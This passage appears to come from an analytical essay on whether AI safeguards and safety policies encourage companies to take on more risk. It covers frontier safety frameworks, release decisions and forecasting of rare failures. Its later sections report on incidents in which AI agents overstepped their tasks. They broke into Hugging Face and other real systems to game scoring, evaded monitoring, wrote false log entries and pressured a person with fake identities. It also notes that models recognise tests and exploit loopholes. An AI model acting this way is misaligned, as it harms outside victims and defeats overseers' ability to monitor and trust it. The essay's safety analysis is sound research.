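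Ouazad and Kahn also built a model in which people decide where to live partly by guessing what the government will do. If a government can commit to a long-term plan, its best policy is to build levees and let them gradually decay, because a promise to maintain them would attract more people to the floodplain. A government that can't commit builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move in. AI companies may face a similar problem if customers expect them to fix whatever goes wrong. Customers could then rely on a system more than its current safety justifies, which would make it harder for the company to withdraw.

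Regulation can also increase exposure. In *Unnatural Disaster*, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that once a levee meets the requirements of the national flood insurance program, the usual restrictions on building in a floodplain no longer apply behind it, so new development can go ahead as if the floodplain did not exist. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) propose that the official boundary of the 100-year floodplain also encourages building in and near areas that flood. A rule that lifted every restriction on an AI developer once it had installed a required safeguard could increase exposure in the same way.

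Levees can even increase the risk to buildings that were already there. UC Davis reports that the Sny levees, on the Mississippi River in Illinois, prevent about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. Yet up to a third of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings behind them face a higher risk of flood damage than they would without the levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. Levees can also push water onto neighboring land. Bradt and Aldy (2023) found in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* that levees raise the value of protected homes by 3% and lower the value of homes exposed to the diverted water by 1%.

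### What people learn from small failures

A minor AI failure makes later failures less likely only if someone notices it and responds, whereas a mild forest fire burns fuel whether or not anyone studies it. Aviation shows how much the response matters. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks after the near miss, in December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit the same mountain after its crew misunderstood the same kind of clearance, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the US government started a confidential system, run by NASA, that collects reports of such incidents and shares the lessons across the industry.

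People can also explain a warning away. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in booster rockets from earlier flights. Managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, partly because every shuttle had come back safely. The small failures therefore increased their confidence in a dangerous design, much as years of uneventful flying reassured the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case.

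As systems become very safe, even careful investigators have less to learn from. The safety researcher René Amalberti argued in 2001 that disasters in the safest industries tend to come from unusual combinations of events that seem harmless on their own. If so, reports of past incidents are a poor guide to the next disaster.

Guardrails could make this problem worse for AI by hiding minor failures without removing their cause. Suppose a flaw in an AI agent causes 100 minor incidents for every disaster, in random order, and engineers need to see ten incidents before they can find and fix it. They have a 91% chance of seeing ten before the first disaster. If a guardrail blocks 99% of the minor incidents without recording them and does nothing to prevent disasters, engineers see minor incidents only as often as disasters, and that chance drops to about 0.1%.

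The flaw is no more likely to cause a disaster on any given day, but engineers will probably not find it in time. If the guardrail instead recorded every incident it blocked, and engineers read the records, they would still have a 91% chance of finding the flaw in time, and users would avoid nearly all the minor harm. A company can therefore learn from small failures without letting them hurt people, but it needs to treat a blocked action as evidence of a flaw rather than proof that the system is safe.

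Developers can also deliberately cause failures in settings where the failures do little harm, as foresters burn undergrowth in mild weather. For example, they could switch off a guardrail in a secure test environment and see what the agent does without it. This may reveal flaws that the guardrail normally hides, including some it would fail to block in a more dangerous form. Records of blocked actions are less useful for finding these flaws because they contain only the failures the guardrail recognized.

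## How safeguards have affected what AI companies release

Developers can learn from the failures that safeguards block, but they also use safeguards to decide what they may release. Once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, a typical frontier safety policy requires adequate safeguards before the company goes further. The policy holds the model back only until those safeguards exist, so better safeguards allow the release of more capable models by design. In effect, companies' own policies include part of the claim's second link, that people respond to safety by taking on more capability, autonomy or scale.

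### Safeguards as a condition of release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with Critical capability, the next level up, also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Staff set out the safeguards and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI says a group of company leaders reviews each report, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Top leadership can reject the recommendation.

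This version of the framework dates from April 2025. Fortune (2025) contrasted it with OpenAI's earlier promise to release nothing above "medium risk". That contrast overstates the change, because OpenAI already scored risk after safeguards under the earlier framework. It could release a model that was dangerous on its own if safeguards brought the score down to medium.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.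 Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plan differ most for the most dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model could replace one of the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal it. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. In its own plan, the company promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of misuse.

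Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Trammell's hypothetical developer makes the same comparison when it chooses how much capability to deploy. Unlike a fixed limit on risk, this comparison permits more risk when the benefits are greater, so a more useful model may pass even if it is riskier than the last one.

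### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some policies also make a company's safeguards depend on its competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counted thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, considered how much their models added to the risk that competitors' models already posed.

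OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's 2025 framework went further, at least on paper. It counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Taken literally, once two companies have models that could each enable the same attack, neither model counts as a critical risk.

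The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one company's model may achieve little if a terrorist can already get help from another's. Anthropic argues more broadly in its 2026 policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

Williams and colleagues reply that the argument holds only under certain conditions. The terrorist has to know about the weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. A company would also have to judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, but much of that information is secret, and companies struggle to assess even their own models.

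The argument is weakest for accidents, because their number depends on how many people use a system. Suppose a small company's chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and gives harmful health advice in 1 out of 10,000. A larger company's chatbot has 100 million conversations a month and does so in 1 out of 100,000, so each causes 1,000 cases a month. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards until its failure rate is only 20% below its rival's, its chatbot will still be safer per conversation, but it will cause 8,000 cases a month, and the total will rise from 2,000 to 9,000.

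Williams and colleagues worry that each company may correctly see its own change as minor while the industry's total risk keeps growing. For example, if each change raises total risk by 5%, 15 changes will more than double it.

Anthropic has since removed the clause that Williams and colleagues criticized. Its new commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no one else will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

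Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve. The company still makes the decision, but needing both approvals makes it harder to do so quietly.

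These clauses differ from risk compensation because they let a company relax its safeguards when a rival becomes less safe. They also make it harder to know what a company would do without a given safeguard. It might hold the model back, or it might conclude that a rival's behavior had made the safeguard unnecessary.

### Problems that leaders can see

A policy can require safeguards only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Wei Dai uses this limit to argue that solving the safety problems leaders can see leads companies to deploy AI sooner, while other problems remain unsolved. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognize and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

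The argument and the two main replies to it are easiest to compare using invented dates. Suppose researchers will solve the visible problems in year 6 and the less visible ones in year 8, but extra work could solve the visible ones in year 4.

| | Visible problems solved | Less visible problems solved | System released | Years in use with visible problems | Years in use with less visible problems |
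|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait, no extra work | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaders wait, extra work | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaders don't wait, no extra work | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Leaders don't wait, extra work | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Leaders wait, extra work helps with both | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 4 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows show Dai's argument. Extra work brings the release forward by two years, so people use the system for four years instead of two before anyone has solved the less visible problems.

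Several readers of Dai's post doubted that leaders wait. One pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders release the system in year 3 regardless, extra work only helps, because it cuts people's exposure to visible problems from three years to one.

The last row corresponds to a reply that Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback. In Dai's summary, a less legible problem may depend on more legible ones, as when researchers need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Extra work then brings both dates forward, and people are better off if the second date moves by more than the first. Dai would question how strong this dependence is and ask whether even less legible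 problems would be safer to work on.

Dai concludes that the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, which would be almost as good as solving them. This conclusion depends as much as the original argument does on leaders delaying release until the problems they can see are solved. If they release systems with known problems, showing them more problems will achieve much less.

The main question is therefore whether a visible problem has ever delayed a release, and whether the company then released the model once it had dealt with the problem. Since 2022, the answers have differed by model.

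### ChatGPT and human feedback

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 after training it on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Some people see this method as the first safety technique that made it possible to release a powerful product.

Some evidence supports this view. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When asked to be respectful, the models trained on feedback gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put a science model called Galactica online without such training. It took the public demonstration down after three days because users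 had shown that the model produced convincing nonsense. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI kept it online.

OpenAI had also been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so it was willing to release a language model without this training. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the basic models behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for almost a year before the chatbot came out. Safety concerns therefore don't seem to have held the technology back.

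Without training on human feedback, OpenAI or a competitor would probably still have released a chatbot, but a clumsier one that fewer people wanted to use. Nobody knows how much longer a popular chatbot would have taken. The training probably increased exposure mainly by making the product better, which is different from risk compensation. Because the same training made answers both more useful and less offensive, nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

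### Claude Opus 4 and the unfinished test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make weapons such as biological ones. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need these protections. Anthropic explained that such evaluations are difficult and take longer as models get closer to a threshold.

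Anthropic's policy at the time required it either to have adequate safeguards or to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold. ASL-3 protections allowed Anthropic to release the model before it knew how dangerous the model was. Without them, it would have had to finish that case, change its policy or delay the release, so the safeguards probably brought the release forward.

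Releasing Opus 4 early may still have been safer than waiting. It had the protections the policy required for a model above the threshold, so if it was below, its users got extra protection against a danger that did not yet exist. The main risk of the early release was that the safeguards might not work as well as Anthropic thought.

It is unclear how long the alternative would have taken, partly because Anthropic could change its own requirements. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders, such as highly skilled employees, from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal one and that the bigger danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That reasoning may be sound, but because Anthropic could narrow a requirement so close to a release, its requirements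 don't reliably show what it would have done without the safeguard.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, compares Mythos Preview to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on much more dangerous climbs.

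As the claim predicts, the system behaves better but the danger is greater, because it can do more and people trust it with more. In a before-and-after comparison, the added danger more than offsets the safety gained from better behavior. But the comparison doesn't show that better alignment led Anthropic to build a more capable model. Anthropic could measure the finished model's alignment only after most of the training, so it would probably have built the model anyway. In that case, better alignment made a dangerous model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. It may also have made Anthropic more willing to use the model for important work, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

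Anthropic's next decision counts against the claim. It restricted its best-behaved model because of what other people might do with it, giving access only to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Its policy doesn't seem to have required this, since the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

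Without the restriction, anyone with an account might have been able to look for flaws before software makers had repaired them. The restriction reduced exposure, but only for a limited time, because OpenAI had made a model with broadly similar abilities generally available by September. It is unknown how many attacks the restriction prevented in those months.

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release. If new safeguards were the reason the model was made public rather than restricted, this would support the claim that companies take more risk when they have better protection. Anthropic would have had just as good a reason for a general release if Fable 5 was less dangerous to begin with, or if software makers had used the delay to repair the worst flaws, but neither of these explanations would support the claim.

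### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of safeguards determining a release, because OpenAI stopped some of its work when it considered its safeguards too weak and resumed once they were stronger. The problems began when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other computer systems, in what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, tests suggested that Astra might be OpenAI's first model with Critical cyber capability.

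| 2026 | OpenAI's decisions on Astra |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Decides that Astra may have Critical cyber capability |
| August 18 | Announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned training run |
| August 28 | Restarts a paused training run with new safeguards |
| September 1 | Confirms that Astra has Critical capability |
| September 3 | Releases Astra |

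OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new safeguards for training and testing. OpenAI more strictly isolated the computers that run AI-written code from the internet and from each other. It also extended automated monitoring to all training and tests in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the restart on August 28 to the new safeguards.

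OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. It limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

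There is unusually good evidence about what would have happened without the safeguards. OpenAI had a written rule against releasing such a model, paused some of its training, and gave dates for the pause and the restart. Without the new safeguards, Astra would almost certainly have come out later, though it is harder to say how much later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, which made a long delay expensive. OpenAI might also have used its clause about rivals if another company had released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

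The safeguards made Astra less dangerous, but they also allowed OpenAI to sell it to many more people, so they did not necessarily make the public safer. Suppose that general release gave 1,000 times as many people access as a program for trusted testers. If the harm from each misuse stayed the same, the safeguards would have to make serious misuse 1,000 times rarer per user to keep expected harm from rising. Each misuse by an ordinary customer probably did less harm, because only the trusted testers had the strongest capabilities, so a somewhat smaller reduction would be enough. OpenAI has good reason to know these numbers, but outsiders can only guess.

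Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the restrictions would also prevent some government agencies and businesses from finding and repairing flaws in their own systems. The article quotes OpenAI as saying that, based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the danger arose inside the company, where unreleased models ran without those safeguards.

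Astra supports part of Dai's argument, because a problem that leaders could see delayed the model and solving it brought the release forward. Another problem did not stop the release. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests Astra was more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized tasks, but that it was harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which is one way of checking a model's behavior. Leaders knew about this problem too, but they seem to have waited only for the one that their own policy named. This fits the view of readers who doubted that leaders wait for every problem they can see.

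Anthropic made the opposite choice that August. Axios reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. This fits the second link of the claim, since the company gave trust in its protection as a reason to keep its pace. But it shows compensation only if Anthropic would have slowed down with weaker measures. Companies also have reason to praise their safety measures when a competitor's have just failed, and Anthropic may have had no model that called for a pause.

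### Models held back and warnings ignored

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Without the tests, OpenAI would probably have given customers a worse-behaved model in October, because it had already planned the release. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the tests changed which model people got and delayed it by weeks.

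This is the effect Trammell expected evaluations to have on a developer that overestimates its model's safety. The case also shows that a developer can respond to a bad result even when no rival has done the same. However, it provides little evidence about what companies do after a good result, which is when they would take more risk if the claim is true.

OpenAI now wants to apply the same kind of check earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company regards full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a distant goal. Such a rule would catch dangers that arise before release. Each satisfactory document would also permit the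 next run, so the quality of the documents would matter even more than it does now.

The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were OpenAI's own. Findings from outside the company seem to have much less influence. For Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, researchers collected 449 reports on advanced models that government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the findings:

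| | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies therefore responded in this way to only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

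The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. Companies may have fixed other problems quietly or for several reasons at once, so the true share is probably higher than 14%, though the study can't show how much higher.

The result is bad news for outside evaluators, but it also weakens one version of the claim. Good results from outside tests can rarely be the reason for a release if bad results rarely delay one. Outside tests may still reassure customers or governments. Good results from internal tests are much more likely to lead companies to take more risk, because companies have stopped work over bad ones.

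### Fewer incidents per use and larger losses

Companies' release decisions don't show how much harm followed. Trout and colleagues, who examined trends in harm for insurers that want to cover AI agents, report that incidents have become rarer relative to use, but the most severe ones have become worse. This pattern would be consistent with safety measures preventing ordinary failures while the danger shifted to rare, severe ones.

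The evidence that the rate is falling is the stronger half of the argument, though it is still rough. Trout and colleagues divided an index of incidents by an index of use, each built from several sources of data. They checked how much the result depended on any one or two sources by leaving them out, and they discuss biases in both indices. Public records miss harm that nobody notices or reports, so if reporting got worse while use grew, the measured rate would fall even if AI had not become safer. More reporting would raise the measured rate and hide some of the improvement.

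The evidence for growing losses is much weaker and consists mostly of examples, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2025 and 2026. Trout and colleagues write only that the upper limit of severity "appears to be rising". A lawsuit is an accusation, and it may come long after the harm. Such cases also concern what chatbots told people, so they provide little evidence about agents that act for a business. Many of the report's authors work for insurers or related companies, which would benefit if customers thought AI risk was large enough to insure.

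The largest loss can also grow simply because more people use AI. Suppose losses above any given size become four times rarer each time that size doubles. If the number of incidents quadruples, the largest one will typically be twice as bad, even though the average incident is no worse. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If use grew fourfold and incidents per use fell by half, incidents would still double, and the largest would typically be about 40% worse. Incidents per use can therefore fall while the largest loss grows, even if a typical failure is no worse than before.

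Under this explanation, the large losses are still harmful, but they may come from growth in exposure, which is one of the things the claim says safety measures encourage. To find out whether severity has also risen, researchers would need to compare the full range of losses, not just the worst cases, across different years and among similar uses of AI.

Another explanation, from Trout and colleagues, is that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. This would cause a real increase in severity, but it would happen whether or not safety measures had led companies to use the agents more. The trend is consistent with compensation but does not establish it.

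A survey of customers may be the report's most useful evidence for the second link. About 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. These companies are holding back for safety reasons, which is the condition for compensation that critics of Trammell's model thought developers did not meet. If AI becomes more reliable, or if insurers agree to cover its mistakes, many of these companies will probably use it more.

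Their judgment about when it is safe to do so may be poor. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and a company that barely uses agents can manage its risks adequately without a mature system for governing them. But if the underwriters are too optimistic, they will charge too little, which would give cautious companies a reason to expand before their safeguards are ready.

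## Where the measurement of AI risk is weakest

Safety measures have moved danger out of sight only if some areas are measured less well than others and the measures have led people to do more in those areas. A gap in measurement isn't enough to show this, because the gap may always have existed or may have opened because AI became more capable. The most likely places for such a shift are models that companies use internally, safety tests, inputs too rare to turn up in testing, and harms that build up slowly.

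### Models in use inside the company

Millions of people try a popular model once it is public, and many of them report what goes wrong. Before release, only employees and a few outside testers see it, sometimes without the safeguards that protect the public. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies haven't necessarily been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The test results that companies publish before a release may therefore not represent how they have used the model themselves. Chan gave no figures, so it is unclear how common these gaps are.

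One known example is the model behind most of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A policy that checks models only before release would not have covered it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack but could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the model from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

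Measurement is therefore weaker inside companies, at least for outsiders. It is less clear that safety measures have moved activity there. Companies have to run every model internally before releasing it, and OpenAI never meant to sell its prototype, so no release rule kept it inside the company.

The case for displacement is stronger for models that companies hold back for safety reasons but continue to use themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes that article, lists three options that staff are debating: keep future frontier models for internal use only, offer narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models. The first option would be the plainest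 form of displacement. According to Mills, Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Whether internal use would also raise total harm depends largely on the safeguards. If the public used a model 100 million times a day, with one serious failure in every 10 million uses, there would be 10 serious failures a day. If the company instead used it 1 million times a day without the public safeguards, with one serious failure in every 100,000 uses, there would still be 10 a day. With the public safeguards left on, there would be one every 10 days. Each internal failure could be more severe, though, because agents that do research may have access to the company's own computers.

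### When safety tests cause harm

Three organizations discovered in July 2026 that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described one case in its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic described three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

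| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026 | From April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 test runs | 10 of 122 test runs |
| Targets | Hugging Face | Three organizations | An open-source software project and the people who run it |
| Known harm | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Agents took login details and reached company data | None found |

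OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on hacking exercises, an estimated 30% to 40% of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together on ways to cheat. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises, although they recognized that the attack was outside their task. They were trying to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place. According to Gioino, OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.

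Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems they broke into as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An older model continued its attack after identifying its target as real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

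AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions that AISI counted, in 9 of its 43 runs.

### What the records missed

Measurement was weak in all three cases. Anthropic did not learn of incidents dating back to April until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its old test runs. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything either. A random check of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of missing all six bad ones. AISI had no live monitoring of the test and learned of the problem from a general security alert about data leaving its network.

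The OpenAI records are harder to interpret. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false entries, which agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. All the false entries METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyze them. Some of those agents made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied. The agreed scope left out how much damage the attack did, the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

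Other incidents may have left even fewer traces. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organizations between March and September. The agents seem to have been collecting health statistics and other data, possibly for a test. Some records were gone or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out from public information that the agents had reached sensitive data. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

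### Whether safety measures moved danger into testing

Safety measures helped create this exposure, because companies run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is. Testers also switch off safeguards, because if a filter blocked an attack, they couldn't tell whether the model could have carried it out. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI has said much the same about the Hugging Face attack.

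Testers may also have taken less care because they trusted other protections, which is known as risk compensation. Anthropic explains that running models without safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained, so trust in the containment justified removing the safeguards. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving real people, partly because it had not seemed clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Both organizations wrote these explanations afterwards, and neither shows that the testers would have been more careful with worse-behaved models.

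Making the tests safer can also reduce how much testers can measure. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most testing only around the start of October. Tighter limits on internet access may make a test less like a real attack, which would leave testers less certain of what a model can do.

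Test results have become less reliable in other ways. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In contrast, Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of an exercise. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one test that was accidentally impossible, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

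### Forecasting the worst failures among billions of uses

By the rule of three, a few thousand clean tests say little about the worst failures among billions of uses. The forecasting method of Jones, Tong and colleagues gets more information from the same tests by measuring near misses. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how it forecasts the worst case:

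1. Give each test input a score for how close the model came to failing. If *p* is the probability of a harmful answer, one such score is −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
2. Rank the scores. With *M* tests, the share of all inputs that would score higher than the *i*-th highest test is about *i*/(*M* + 1).
3. Take the top ten or so scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a* × score + *b*, where *S* is that share.
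4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*. The forecast for the highest score among *n* real uses is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Suppose that in 999 tests the highest score is −1.5, the tenth highest is −2.0, and the eight scores between them fall on a line. The score then rises by 0.5 each time inputs become ten times rarer.

| Share of inputs with a higher score | Score | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
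| 1 in 100 (tenth-highest test) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion (forecast) | 1.5 | 80% |

No test input had more than about a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, but the line implies that about a thousand inputs in a billion uses would have at least a 37% chance.

The forecast can go wrong even if the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones. Ten scores vary a lot by chance, which on average makes the forecast too high. If the true scores rise faster than the line beyond the tested range, the forecast is too low. The most serious problem is a rare kind of input missing from the tests. If it makes up one input in a million, 999 tests have a 0.1% chance of including it, but a billion uses will include it about 1,000 times.

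The method also fails on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots and scored the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They solve this by training the model until the forecast works. They repeatedly split the training inputs at random into a small set, which stands in for the tests, and a large set, which stands in for real use. They then adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting the large set's highest risk scores from the small set. A model could become more predictable by failing more often, so they let an input influence training only in the direction that lowers its risk score.

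In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank almost eightfold. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training the model directly to lower its risk. That direct training cut the squared error by less than a factor of six, as did correcting the forecast afterwards. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from simply training the agent to perform well. The gain on the toxic prompts was smaller, with a median factor of 3.3 for one small model.

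These results are promising but far from forecasting failures among billions of uses. For the toxic prompts, the researchers used 250 inputs to forecast results for 2,050, and the largest language models they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The training can also teach a model little about kinds of input missing from its training set, so both the training and the tests may still miss a danger that nobody thought of.

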